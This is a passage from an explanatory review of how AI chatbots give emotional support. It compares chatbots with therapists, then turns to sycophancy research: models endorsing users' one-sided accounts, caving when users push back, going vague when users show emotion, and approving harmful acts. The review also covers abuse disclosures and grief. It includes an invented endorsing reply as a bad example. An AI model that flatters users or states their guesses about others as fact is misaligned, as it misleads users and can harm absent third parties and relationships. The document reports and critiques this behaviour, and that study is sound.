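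Only the differences in the first five rows are statistically significant. The chatbots wrote about 1,415 words on average, compared with the therapists' 393. The extra length may partly explain why the chatbots gave more tips and praise, but it can't explain why they asked for detail only half as often as the therapists.

The users' messages were scripted, so they stayed the same whatever the therapists or chatbots asked. The therapists' questions therefore never brought out the facts that would have justified them, and no chatbot had to respond to a user who said they had already tried its suggestion.

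Afterwards the therapists read conversations with ChatGPT and two companion chatbots, Pi and Replika, without knowing which was which. They thought the chatbots validated and reflected feelings well. One said Replika was directive, like a trainee so eager to help that they tell the client what to do. Another liked its suggestions but would have phrased them as questions, so that the client did the thinking. A therapist also pointed out that in some traditional families nobody argues with the father, so advice to reason with him could show the client that the adviser hasn't understood the situation, and the client might stop talking.

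Those chatbots are old now, but newer models showed two of the same faults in longer conversations. Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, simulated seven carers who had each just learned that a relative had dementia. GPT-4.1 played the carers, and four models advised them. For every word from a carer, the advising model wrote between 1.79 words (DeepSeek-V3.2) and 3.26 (Mistral Medium). The advising models' average turns ranged from about 280 to 590 words. The researchers argue that talking this much is a poor way to support someone in shock, because acute stress reduces working memory, and that good crisis support puts listening before information and problem-solving.

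Their claim that all four models solved problems too early fits Mistral Medium much better than the other three. GPT-5.4, which scored the conversations, counted 4.3 instances per conversation for Mistral Medium but only 0.7 to 1.0 for the others. It found little false reassurance and no case of any model rushing past an emotion. GPT-4.1 made nearly two reflections for each question, close to the motivational interviewing benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked almost four questions for each reflection. Notsu and colleagues found a similar questioning habit in a later Claude model. Asking more questions therefore wouldn't suit every model, since one that already asks plenty may need to show more often that it has understood the answers.

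No human counsellor advised the simulated carers, so it's hard to know how bad a ratio of 1.8 is. A good nurse typing an answer to a short question about dementia might also exceed 1. The simulated carers couldn't actually be overwhelmed by a long message, and a single model did all the scoring. The word counts are more reliable because they don't depend on that model's judgement.

Teferra and colleagues tested how a model replies when instructed to follow a clinical method. They took 154 motivational interviewing sessions from public websites, including demonstrations and role-plays as well as real counselling. At each of the 3,706 therapist turns, GPT-4o mini read the conversation so far and wrote its own reply. The replies' similarity in meaning to the therapist's words averaged 0.29, where 1 is a perfect match. An automatic rating of how well the replies suited the context was 0.72 out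 of 1. The two scores were unrelated (a correlation of −0.01), so a reply could suit the context without resembling what the therapist said.

Without scores for random replies, or for a second therapist answering the same client, we can't tell from either number how good the model was. The cases with low similarity are more informative. In these, the therapist was often clarifying a point, asking a direct follow-up question or closing the session, while the model offered empathy and reflection and kept the conversation going. The model had been told to listen and kept doing so when it was time to move on, which is nearly the reverse of the fault that Scholich and colleagues found. It was also still much wordier than the therapists. Prompting can apparently change the balance between advice and reflection more easily than it can teach a model when to use each.

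### Studies in which models matched or beat clinicians

In *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025), 13 experts, most with a background in couple therapy, wrote replies to 18 short scenes from couples' lives, knowing that they were competing with ChatGPT. Their colleagues picked the best human reply to each scene, and the researchers picked the best of ChatGPT's. Then 830 US adults rated the chosen replies on five qualities, such as whether the reply was caring and whether a good therapist would say it.

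ChatGPT averaged 27.7 and the experts 26.1, on a scale from 5 to 35. That gap is about a third of a point on each seven-point question, although Hatch and colleagues report a standardised difference of 1.63, which would usually indicate a very large effect. ChatGPT's replies were also nearly twice as long. Its prompt defined the qualities to aim for, which closely matched those the raters would score, and included a warning that sympathy for one partner can invalidate the other. Few people would write such a prompt during an argument with their partner.

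The raters' beliefs about authorship were associated with a much bigger difference in scores. Replies they thought a therapist had written averaged 29.5, against 23.8 for those they thought ChatGPT had written. Yet they could barely tell the two apart, correctly identifying therapists' replies 56% of the time and ChatGPT's 51%. Hatch and colleagues suspect that the raters disliked the idea of machines acting as therapists. But the raters guessed after reading the replies, so some may have disliked a reply and then concluded that a machine wrote it. Whichever author the raters guessed, ChatGPT's replies still scored higher than the therapists'.

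Clinical raters can favour models too. Napiwotzki and colleagues gave ten therapy scenarios to six models and eight trainee psychotherapists, and two licensed therapists rated the answers without knowing who had written them. On five-point scales, the models averaged 4.33 for empathy and 3.78 for the quality of their validation, against 3.14 and 2.78 for the trainees. After a workshop and five weeks with the course materials, the trainees rose to 3.64 and 3.43, still below the models. The trainees worked on paper and had 90 minutes for all ten scenarios plus 20 multiple-choice questions, so tiredness and lack of time may have led them to write less validation.

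*Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison on length and time. It looks at internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which patients work through exercises online and a therapist answers their messages in writing. Four Danish psychologists and the open model Llama 3.1 70B answered messages from fictitious patients with persistent physical symptoms. The psychologists took a median of 18 minutes per message. They and the model had the same summary of the treatment, and their replies were about equally long. Fifty-four clinicians then rated replies to five of the messages without knowing their source.

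The two sets of replies scored almost the same on overall quality, with 4.00 out of 5 for the model and 3.96 for the psychologists. The psychologists scored slightly higher on helpfulness (3.93 against 3.85), and the model scored higher on empathy (4.31 against 4.08). In written comments, the clinicians described the model's replies as polished but generic, at times too empathetic, and not challenging enough. A translator had put the psychologists' replies into English, which may have made them sound less warm. The model was fairly old and ran on two graphics cards, but it came close to experienced specialists when it had a treatment plan to follow.

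These results conflict less with Scholich and colleagues' than they seem to. Hatch and colleagues' contest, the trainee test and the Danish study all judged written answers to fixed scenarios, which give a therapist little chance to show what a good question would have uncovered. They also largely measured qualities that models produce reliably, such as warmth and professionalism. Knowing the source may matter too, since Scholich and colleagues' therapists knew they were reading chatbots, while Lamm and colleagues' clinicians didn't know which replies came from a model. But that can't explain the counts of questions and suggestions, which don't depend on how much anyone liked the replies.

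### What the American Psychological Association advises

In a health advisory, the American Psychological Association, the main professional body for psychologists in the United States, told people not to rely on chatbots for psychotherapy but said they might serve as a "supportive adjunct" to an ongoing relationship with a therapist (APA, 2025). It contrasted clinicians, who learn both to support and to challenge a patient, with chatbots that agree with users' views.

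The association held the same position in June 2026. APA's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* states that AI is not a safe or effective replacement for a qualified provider, though a new guide accepts careful use. eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health* lists organising one's thoughts and preparing for appointments among the suitable uses. The guide also suggests asking the AI to challenge your thinking or offer other perspectives. This is sensible, but a therapist would do so without being asked, and someone who is sure that their sister hates them may be especially unlikely to ask.

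In a survey of 1,242 psychologists that accompanied the guide, 54% were comfortable with some patients using chatbots and 93% had concerns about certain patients doing so, and a psychologist could hold both views. Only about 6% of those invited completed the survey, so people with strong views may be over-represented. In Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*, the association's chief executive, Arthur Evans, says that psychologists don't oppose building on the technology but that nothing on the market yet has the expertise and safety he wants. In August the association began working with OpenAI on AI and young people's mental health, according to OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026).

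### Should an assistant talk like a therapist at all?

Much of this criticism assumes, questionably, that a chatbot should behave like a therapist. Scholich and colleagues themselves say that assistants exist to provide information and solutions, and companions to act as friends, so it is unsurprising that neither sounds like therapy. Someone who asks how to word an apology to her sister wants help with the wording. She could find it maddening to be asked "What would it mean to you to apologise?", even if that would be an excellent question in therapy.

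Therapists' reluctance to advise also makes most sense within a continuing relationship. A therapist who spends the first session asking questions can give advice the following week, if the client still needs it. The user of a general assistant may read one reply and close the app, and a reply made up only of questions would not have helped them.

Clinicians don't agree on the standard either. When Replika told the scripted user that he seemed to have symptoms of social anxiety, half of the therapists liked the wording and half objected that it sounded like a diagnosis after two messages. Their preferences also changed with the situation. They found ChatGPT's tone robotic and textbook-like, and ranked it last for the family conflict, though that result could be due to chance, but first for the user with depression and suicidal thoughts.

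The schools of therapy differ just as much over advice. Rogers avoided it, but CBT therapists explain how anxiety works and set homework. Behavioural activation, the treatment in the trainee test, relies on planning activities with the patient. In *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (Badawi, Laskar and colleagues, 2026), two raters with psychiatric training scored 4,500 replies from nine models on six qualities, including "guidance". Guidance got the lowest average, 3.80 out of 5, while safety got 4.89 and empathy 4.03. The therapists in Scholich and colleagues' study would have marked down some of the advice that raises a reply's score on this scale.

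Models average 4.27 on the three qualities that Badawi and colleagues class as cognitive and 4.31 on the three they class as affective. These averages don't support as clear a division as the researchers draw when they conclude that models are reliable on facts and structure but less so on feelings. Scores differ more between models, with GPT-4o averaging 4.70 overall and the small Qwen-3 averaging 3.60.

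An assistant can reasonably drop the norms that depend on being someone's therapist, such as withholding a direct answer so that the user reaches it alone, or building a relationship over months. Other norms depend only on how much the speaker knows, and they apply equally to friends, pharmacists and psychologists. When good advice depends on a missing fact, the adviser should ask for it or say how it would change the advice. "If she was at work on Saturday, four hours is nothing" does this in one sentence without turning the chat into therapy. The same reasoning counts against naming a disorder after two messages, or explaining the motives of a girlfriend whose side hasn't been heard. The norm of keeping replies short for someone in distress also has little to do with being a therapist.

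The limit on repeated reassurance also applies to AI assistants, though it may be harder for them to follow. If a user has asked about the locked door six times in one conversation, the model can gently point this out instead of answering a seventh time. But if the user opens a new chat each time and the product keeps no memory between chats, the seventh request looks the same as the first, and a plain, kind answer would be appropriate by almost any standard.

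## When does comforting someone turn into agreeing with them?

Comfort turns into agreement when a reply adopts the user's explanation of events or their view of who is to blame. A reply can comfort someone without taking their side. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) scored about 9,000 GPT-5.6 replies on how much they comforted the user and how much they took the user's side, and found almost no correlation between the two (0.04).

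### Nine behaviours in three groups

Chi and colleagues worked with a clinical psychologist to define nine things a supportive reply can do. For each one, a rater decides whether the reply does it and, if so, how strongly, from 1 to 4. The researchers then ran a factor analysis, which groups measures much as Biber's method groups linguistic features, and found that the nine behaviours fell into three groups.

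| Group | Behaviours | Share of replies containing each behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Validating the emotion; calming the user; affirming the user's worth | 80 to 93% |
| Reframe | Offering another interpretation; explaining some psychology; disagreeing with the user about who is to blame | 68 to 85% |
| Endorse | Agreeing with the user about who is to blame; stating the user's guesses about motives or outcomes as fact; raising the emotional intensity | 19 to 40% |

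Soothe is broader than validation because it includes reassurance and praise. Endorse is also slightly broader than endorsement because it includes replies that encourage stronger emotion, such as telling an annoyed user that she ought to be livid.

Endorse measures agreement with whatever the user believes, including harsh beliefs about themselves, so a high score usually reflects flattering replies but can reflect cruel ones. If someone writes "I'm a selfish mother", a reply that agrees counts towards Endorse, and a reply that tells her she isn't selfish counts towards Reframe.

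### One complaint, three replies

Suppose a woman writes, "Daniel was on his phone for most of our anniversary dinner. When I mentioned it, he said I was being dramatic. He obviously doesn't care about us any more." She saw the phone and heard the remark, but she is guessing about his feelings. That guess is also the part that hurts most, so a sympathetic reply is most likely to go wrong there.

| Approach | Reply | What happens to her guess |
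|---|---|---|
| Validation only | "That sounds like a lonely way to spend an anniversary. No wonder you're upset." | The reply leaves it alone. |
| Endorsement | "No wonder you're upset. He's shown you where you rank, and he called you dramatic so he wouldn't have to face it. That's toxic." | The reply states it as fact, adds another motive and condemns him. |
| Validation plus reframing | "That sounds like a lonely way to spend an anniversary, and 'dramatic' must have stung. I can't tell why he was on his phone. He may be pulling away, or something may have been going wrong at work. Has he been like this for a while?" | The reply treats it as one possibility. |

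All three replies validate her feeling, two of them in the same words. The endorsing reply also shows all three Endorse behaviours. It presents motives as certain, judges Daniel, and introduces the word "toxic", which is much stronger than anything she wrote. The model made up the idea that he was avoiding something, so she could leave the conversation with a grievance she didn't have before.

Validation alone is probably enough if she only wants someone to hear her. If she had ended with "Am I overreacting?", validation alone would not answer her question. Reframing could, but an innocent explanation that comes too soon can sound like taking Daniel's side. The sample reply reduces that risk by responding to her feeling first and including her own explanation as a possibility. Its closing question is useful because the answer might show that she is right.

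### Asking the model to be a friend or a therapist

Chi and colleagues tested how a persona changes this balance. They took 2,991 posts from four Reddit communities, about half from people venting and half from people seeking advice. GPT-5.6 answered each post once with no system prompt, once with a system prompt saying it was the writer's close friend, and once with one saying it was the writer's licensed therapist. Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 then scored the replies.

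| Change from the default, in standard deviations | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend persona | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist persona | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

Both personas made the replies more soothing, but the friend persona raised endorsement while the therapist persona lowered it. The shifts in Endorse look small in standard deviations, but the friend persona was 13 percentage points more likely than the therapist persona to state a user's guess as fact, and 7 points more likely to agree about blame. It was no more likely to raise the emotional intensity, so it may sound quite calm even when it tells the woman that Daniel has stopped caring.

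When Chi and colleagues adjusted for reply length, the gap in soothing between the two personas was no longer reliable, but the gap in endorsement grew to 0.43 standard deviations.

The models also agreed more with people who were venting than with people asking for advice. Replies to venting posts scored 0.58 standard deviations higher on Soothe and 0.31 higher on Endorse, though the Endorse gap fell to 0.23 after adjustment for the post's length, topic, negative emotion and amount of conflict. The two sets of posts came mostly from different people, so other differences between the writers could explain part of the gap. The friend persona also increased endorsement more for venting posts, so someone who asks a chatbot to be a friend and then vents gets added endorsement from both the persona and the venting.

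The exact wording of the persona may matter too. An earlier design used GPT-5.3, less closely matched instructions for the two personas, and only two overall scores, "regulation" and "escalation". Chi and colleagues compared the old and new set-ups on 1,000 posts. The friend persona raised both scores in each set-up, but its effect on regulation, which mixed soothing with reframing, was about two-thirds smaller in the new one. Its effect on escalation, which used the same three behaviours as Endorse, was a little over a quarter smaller. The direction of the effect therefore seems much more dependable than its size. The model and the instructions changed together, so it isn't clear which made the effects smaller.

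### Why readers miss endorsement

Two annotators from a university counselling programme checked 60 of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with each other was 0.80 for Soothe and 0.69 for Reframe, but only 0.40 for Endorse. The two scoring models' agreement with the annotators' average was between 0.63 and 0.72 for all three groups, which is good enough for comparing thousands of replies. But the human ratings are an unreliable standard for Endorse, because the annotators often disagreed about whether a reply had taken the user's side.

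Untrained readers found endorsement even harder to spot. Chi and colleagues had 94 US adults each read one post and its three replies, so that about three people judged each reply. By majority vote, they caught 18 of the 30 cases of endorsement that both trained annotators had marked, or 60%, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be between 42% and 75%. They caught 86% of the cases of soothing. They seldom saw endorsement where there was none, correctly ruling it out in 86% of those cases.

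The readers noticed some difference in style, guessing the persona correctly 48% of the time when chance would give 33%. Yet they rated the friend's replies at 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness and the therapist's at 2.78, a difference too small to matter. One likely reason is that endorsement sounds like understanding. Another is that the readers, like the model, had only the poster's version of events, so anyone who had accepted that Daniel doesn't care would see nothing wrong with a reply that repeated it.

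High user ratings are therefore poor evidence for a developer that a model isn't taking sides. Chi and colleagues scored only the first reply to each post and measured nothing about the people who might have received it, so their results can't show whether taking sides harms anyone, for example by prolonging anger or damaging a relationship.

### Relationship conversations with Claude

In Anthropic's data on whole conversations with real users, the risk of sycophancy varied widely by topic. The company's classifier found it in 9% of 37,657 conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The spirituality rate may be high partly because a model has little evidence with which to contradict someone's reading of a dream or a sign.

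Anthropic concentrated on relationship conversations because they made up about a third of all the sycophantic conversations, though only 12% of the guidance sample. In one common pattern, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong. In another, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to. Both count as endorsement, and the second shows that Claude can side with a user even when there is no quarrel and no one to blame.

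#### What happens when users push back

Users pushed back on Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other topics. Across all topics, the sycophancy rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic suggests that Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it hard to stay neutral under pressure, especially after hearing only one side.

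Pushback alone explains very little of the difference between topics. If pushback raised the rate from 9% to 18% everywhere, its being six percentage points more common in relationship conversations would add only about half a point to their rate, and the gap is about 16 points. Part of the doubling may also come from the classifier, because one of its criteria is whether Claude holds its position when challenged, and Claude can fail that test only if someone challenges it.

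The one-sided account is probably more important. A model can check a user's reasoning about a mortgage against facts that don't depend on the user, but when a user asks whether a boyfriend is selfish, nearly all the evidence comes from the person who is angry with him. People choose what to include, usually without meaning to mislead, and a long, detailed message can seem thorough while leaving out the same things as a short one. This can't be the whole explanation, since people also give one-sided accounts of their bosses.

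Even a mild follow-up may make a model accept more of the user's story. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gave two small models 2,400 requests for romantic advice and then asked "Are you sure?" In half of the requests, the user assumed they were right, for example by writing that their jealousy was valid. Human raters judged that GPT-5 Mini accepted that assumption in 56 to 78% of its first replies to such requests, depending on the phrasing, and in 93 to 99% of its second replies. Gemini 3 Flash showed no consistent rise. This is weak evidence, because the models had to answer in 100 tokens (roughly 75 words) and the automatic scorers didn't find the same jump in GPT-5 Mini.

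#### Retraining and the stress test

Anthropic based its synthetic training scenarios about relationships on the ways users push back. In some, the user criticised Claude's first assessment, and in others the user gave a lot of one-sided detail.

Anthropic tested the resulting models on conversations that people had shared through its feedback button, in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. It gave the new model part of each conversation as though the new model had written the earlier replies. This makes it harder for the model to change course, because models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have said already. Claude Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate in conversations about relationships was half that of Opus 4.6.

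In one of these conversations, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. The model had to use those earlier statements to reply without either agreeing with the user or contradicting them.

Anthropic does not claim that the new scenarios caused the improvement. Many things change between two generations of a model, and the company had no otherwise identical Opus 4.7 trained without the scenarios for comparison. Sycophancy also fell in topics that the scenarios didn't cover, which could mean that the training on relationships affected other topics too, or that some other change in training made the model franker about everything. The stress test is therefore better evidence that the newer model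 resists pressure than of why it does. Claude also graded the test, and people checked only a small subset of its verdicts.

### The same story about somebody else

Another way to test whether a model is siding with the user is to present the same story as someone else's. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, using 200 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They first asked seven models to comment on the actions of "the narrator", then sent each model the same posts as ordinary messages from a user.

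When a model criticised the narrator, it withheld the criticism from the user in between 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46% (Llama 3.3) of cases. The reverse was rare. In one example, a man on a jury recognised the defendant as someone who had been a jerk at college, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. The model called this highly unethical when asked about the narrator, but when addressing the man himself, it suggested only that mentioning the connection might have been a good idea.

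The comparison is not quite even because the prompt about the narrator asked for an evaluation, while the user's message came with no added instruction. A reply that offered sympathy without judgement counted as finding the user not at fault, so some of the 28 to 46% are replies that gave no verdict. That matters less when nobody asked for one, but people who post in that community usually do, so these replies often leave their question unanswered.

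Li and colleagues then added a note to the system prompt about how the user had been feeling recently. The model addresses the user both with and without the note, so the two versions are comparable. On average, describing the user as lonely raised the share of withheld criticism by 12.9 percentage points, and describing them as distressed raised it by 10.3. In the juror's case, the model dropped its remark about disclosure and told him that some satisfaction was understandable.

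The researchers conclude that negative emotion works as a signal of vulnerability, and that models hold back criticism from the people who may most need it. However, joy also raised the share, by 7.8 points. Most of the effect seems to come from any information about the user's emotions, and sadness or loneliness adds a smaller amount. The experiment did not test unemotional facts, such as the user having recently moved house, so these might also soften a model's verdict.

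Claude reacted more when the user mentioned the feeling directly than when it appeared in the system prompt. When the user had disclosed distress earlier in the conversation, the share of criticism Claude withheld rose by 16 points. This resembles ordinary use, where someone says they have had an awful month and then asks whether they were unfair to their sister.

Models often responded to emotion by becoming vague. In a companion test with 400 posts that expressed unpopular opinions, adding a note that the user was angry made GPT-4o 63 percentage points more likely to abandon its disagreement and take no position, though this figure is based on only about 38 posts. Li and colleagues call this evasive sycophancy. It can look like tact or balance, and a check that looks only for agreement would miss it.

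### What agreement does to a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) provides the best-known evidence that agreement affects people. It examines "social sycophancy", which means affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image even when the user has made no factual claim to agree with. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you", the answer both contradicts and flatters the user. Chi and colleagues' scheme would count that answer under Reframe, so a low Endorse score doesn't rule out this kind of sycophancy.

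#### How often models approve

Cheng and colleagues first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models approved of what the user had done or planned to do 48% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the community had ruled against the writer, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature, they approved of the act 47% of the time.

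The human figure for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers chose posts on which the community had found the writer at fault. For the advice requests and the harmful acts, the rates cover only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which were less than a third of a typical model's replies. The 47% therefore doesn't mean that models approved of nearly half of all the harmful acts.

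Models usually showed approval indirectly, without telling users they were right. Stanford (2026) describes a user who had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a "genuine desire" to understand the relationship. It had no way of confirming this good motive, just as the endorsing reply about the anniversary dinner had no way of confirming the bad one it attributed to Daniel.

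#### Three experiments

Cheng and colleagues then measured how such replies affect people. In two experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In a third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an approving or disapproving model for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower the approving group scored than the disapproving group on seven-point scales.

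| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person, and 75% of those who had received disapproving responses apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people could compare the model's response with their own memories. Half a point is still a noticeable change in how someone intends to treat a friend or partner after one short chat.

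Tone made no significant difference to either outcome. A friendly, human-sounding reply had much the same effect as a flat one that took the same position, so making a model sound cooler would not solve this problem. Training a model to be warmer, however, can change its position as well as its tone. Labelling the reply as human or AI made no significant difference either, even though participants trusted the AI less.

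Participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in the two experiments in the table's first and last rows, they were 13% more likely to say they would return. Some described an approving model as "objective" or "fair". Approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain why people became less inclined to apologise.

#### Compared with what?

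The experiments show that approval and disapproval lead to different results, but without a neutral group or a group that used no AI, they can't show which of the two influenced participants. Approval may have made them stubborn, or disapproval may have persuaded them to apologize. If the effect came mainly from disapproval, the experiments are better evidence for the value of frank criticism than for the harm of agreement.

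Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), a later team that included Cheng and Lee, compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one. In an additional study of 1,099 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, the sycophantic model did not make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less after one conversation. These outcomes differ from feeling right and wanting to make amends, since someone can decide not to apologise without thinking worse of the other person. Still, the result suggests that part of the earlier effect came from comparing sycophancy with open disapproval.

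Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so both groups in the later study may have felt that the model was on their side. Validation alone can also come across as agreement. The woman who hears only "No wonder you're upset" could reasonably conclude that the assistant agrees with her about Daniel.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared people who used a chatbot with people who used no AI. The 1,500 participants said which way they were leaning, then made choices in 30 economic tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, chatbot users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who used no AI, apparently because the slanted advice still contained useful information.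 A more sycophantic version of the chatbot weakened this effect but didn't reverse it.

This is a good reason not to assume that every flattering reply makes people more extreme, but it may not apply to a marriage. In an investment task, the model can supply facts the user lacks, whereas in a quarrel the user already has nearly all the facts and the model can only present them differently. People in a quarrel may also feel hurt or ashamed, which is unlikely when choosing between investments.

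### Whose side a couples therapist takes

Couples therapists regularly deal with competing accounts, but unlike chatbots, they can usually hear both. In the 1980s, a group of family therapists in Milan led by Mara Selvini Palazzoli described a therapist as neutral if the family couldn't say afterwards whose side the therapist had taken. The psychiatrist Ivan Boszormenyi-Nagy used the term "multidirected partiality" for a warmer version, in which the therapist sides with each person in turn and also considers those who are absent.

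Boszormenyi-Nagy's version suits an assistant better because it doesn't require the model to be cold towards the only person in the conversation. Guessing what Daniel would say isn't a way for the model to be fair to him, since it would replace the wife's speculation with its own. The model can ask her what he said when she raised it, or what he would probably say if he were in the conversation. It can also suggest something she could say whether he was bored or dealing with a crisis, such as telling him that the evening felt lonely and asking what was going on.

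The comparison between a chatbot and a couples therapist has limits. A couple in therapy has agreed to a process that serves both of them, while someone who opens a chatbot has not. An individual therapist, like a chatbot, hears only one side, and is more loyal to that client than a couples therapist could be. Friends often take sides, and people sometimes go to a friend for that reason.

This question came up in *Science* after the experiments appeared. Simanaitis Says (2026), a blog, describes a July 2026 letter from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, who called sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on signals from users. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human comparison is perfect and that the right one depends on the role people expect AI to play. They compared AI with strangers who had no stake in the conflict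 because many users see AI as a neutral outside opinion. They say it is still an open question whether close friends would agree with the user more or less than strangers do.

A loyal friend can still be honest about what they know, for example by saying "I'm on your side, and I wasn't there." The friend persona's extra endorsement is a problem mainly because so much of it is guesses stated as facts.

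### When agreement is the right response

Sometimes the user is right, and a reply that avoids saying so is unhelpful. If a man's wife promised to be at the hospital during his operation and went to a concert instead, "That was unfair to you" is a reasonable judgement. He may have been wondering whether he was asking too much. Chi and colleagues accept that moral agreement can affirm someone who has been treated unfairly, and that tentative agreement can build rapport. Their raters described what a reply did without judging whether it was appropriate, so justified and unjustified agreement both raise the Endorse score, and a lower score isn't automatically better.

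Abuse is the clearest case. Suppose the woman answers the question about how long Daniel has been like this: "Since he took my bank card. Last week he stood in front of the door so I couldn't leave." Suggesting further innocent explanations would now be dangerous. Abusive partners often tell their victims that they are exaggerating, and a reply about stress at work would repeat that message more gently. A better reply might be, "Taking your card and blocking the door are not OK, whatever was going on for him. You didn't cause that. Are you safe right now, and is it safe to write to me on this phone?" It could then offer a domestic abuse helpline number without pressing her to leave, since leaving can be dangerous.

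That reply endorses her account of what happened and says who is responsible, but it makes no claim about Daniel's motives or character. Such a claim is unnecessary because no motive would make it acceptable to trap someone in a room. Couples therapists make a similar exception. Many see each partner alone to ask about violence, and they generally avoid joint sessions when one partner is afraid of the other, because an honest answer in the session could lead to punishment at home.

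The model still has only her word, and the two mistakes it could make have very different consequences. If it agrees with a false or exaggerated account, it is unfair to a man who isn't in the conversation, and she may act on its agreement. If it questions a true account, she may stop asking for help.

When victims blame themselves, agreeing with them is harmful. If someone writes "I shouldn't have provoked him", the supportive reply contradicts them: "You're not responsible for him hitting you." That reply is similar in form to "You did what's right for you", which Cheng and colleagues give as an example of flattery. Only the facts of each situation make the first reply right and the second wrong.

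People who abuse their partners use chatbots too, and they may describe themselves as the injured party. A user who writes "She winds me up until I lose it" may be in real distress, but he is giving only his side. A model that has learned to accept the account of anyone who sounds hurt would comfort him and agree that his partner was to blame. A better response would acknowledge that he is upset, ask what "lose it" means, and say plainly that being provoked doesn't excuse hurting or frightening her.

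## How do models speak to people who are grieving?

A reply to someone who has just lost a parent can go wrong by explaining the death away, pressing them to move on or treating ordinary sorrow as an illness. Researchers have documented these mistakes in people's condolences, but few studies have tested how general AI assistants respond to messages about a death.

### What mourners want to hear

Every bereaved parent interviewed for *Consoling the Bereaved* described hurtful remarks, such as "It was God's will" and "You can have another baby." The first gives the death a purpose, and the second treats the child as replaceable. Avoidance hurt too. Some acquaintances turned the other way in public, and one parent said, "People don't acknowledge my child existed."

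*Support needs, support use and perceived helpfulness of support* followed people who lost someone during the COVID-19 pandemic. They badly needed to talk, but friends and relatives often avoided the conversation, fell back on platitudes or gave unsolicited advice. Support also tended to fade while people still needed it. Even so, in *Support needs of Australians bereaved during the COVID-19 pandemic*, two-thirds of participants named family and friends as their most helpful support, partly because of shared experience. A model can avoid platitudes, but it has no shared experience to offer.

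The usual advice for comforting bereaved people, which follows from these complaints, is to say plainly that the person has died, avoid pointing out silver linings, and let the mourner choose what to talk about and for how long.

The dual process model, which the psychologists Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut published in 1999, helps explain why the mourner should choose what to talk about. It describes grieving people as moving back and forth between the loss itself and the changes it brings, such as running a household alone. People also need time off from both. A widower who asks how to close a joint account two days after the funeral isn't necessarily avoiding his feelings, and an AI model that steers him back to them may interrupt a useful part of grieving.

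Older theories held that mourners had to detach themselves from the person who died. Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman challenged this in 1996 with the idea of continuing bonds. They argued that many people keep up a relationship with the dead, for example by talking to a photograph, and that this is a normal part of mourning.

For most people, grief eases without treatment. According to *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, about 9.8% of people develop prolonged grief disorder after a natural death, and 49% after an unnatural one such as a suicide or an accident. People with the disorder have an intense, lasting yearning for the dead person or preoccupation with them, which disrupts daily life and exceeds what is normal in their culture. American psychiatrists diagnose it in adults at least 12 months after the death, while the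 World Health Organization's criteria require at least six. Therapy designed for prolonged grief is worth offering at that stage. Someone who is suicidal or severely depressed needs help straight away, however recent the death.

### A reply four days after a death

Suppose someone writes on a Monday, "Mum died on Thursday. The undertaker needs her clothes by tomorrow and I can't open the wardrobe." The left-hand column contains a complete invented reply, one sentence per row.

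| Reply | How it follows the advice | A version that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry your mum has died." | It names the death plainly and uses the writer's own word for her. | "At least she's at peace now." |
| "No wonder you can't open the wardrobe." | It treats the reaction as ordinary. | "Avoidance is a common symptom of grief." |
| "Someone else could choose the clothes, or the undertaker may be able to give you another day." | It limits the advice to the problem the writer raised. | "Try journalling, keep to a routine and consider seeing a grief counsellor." |
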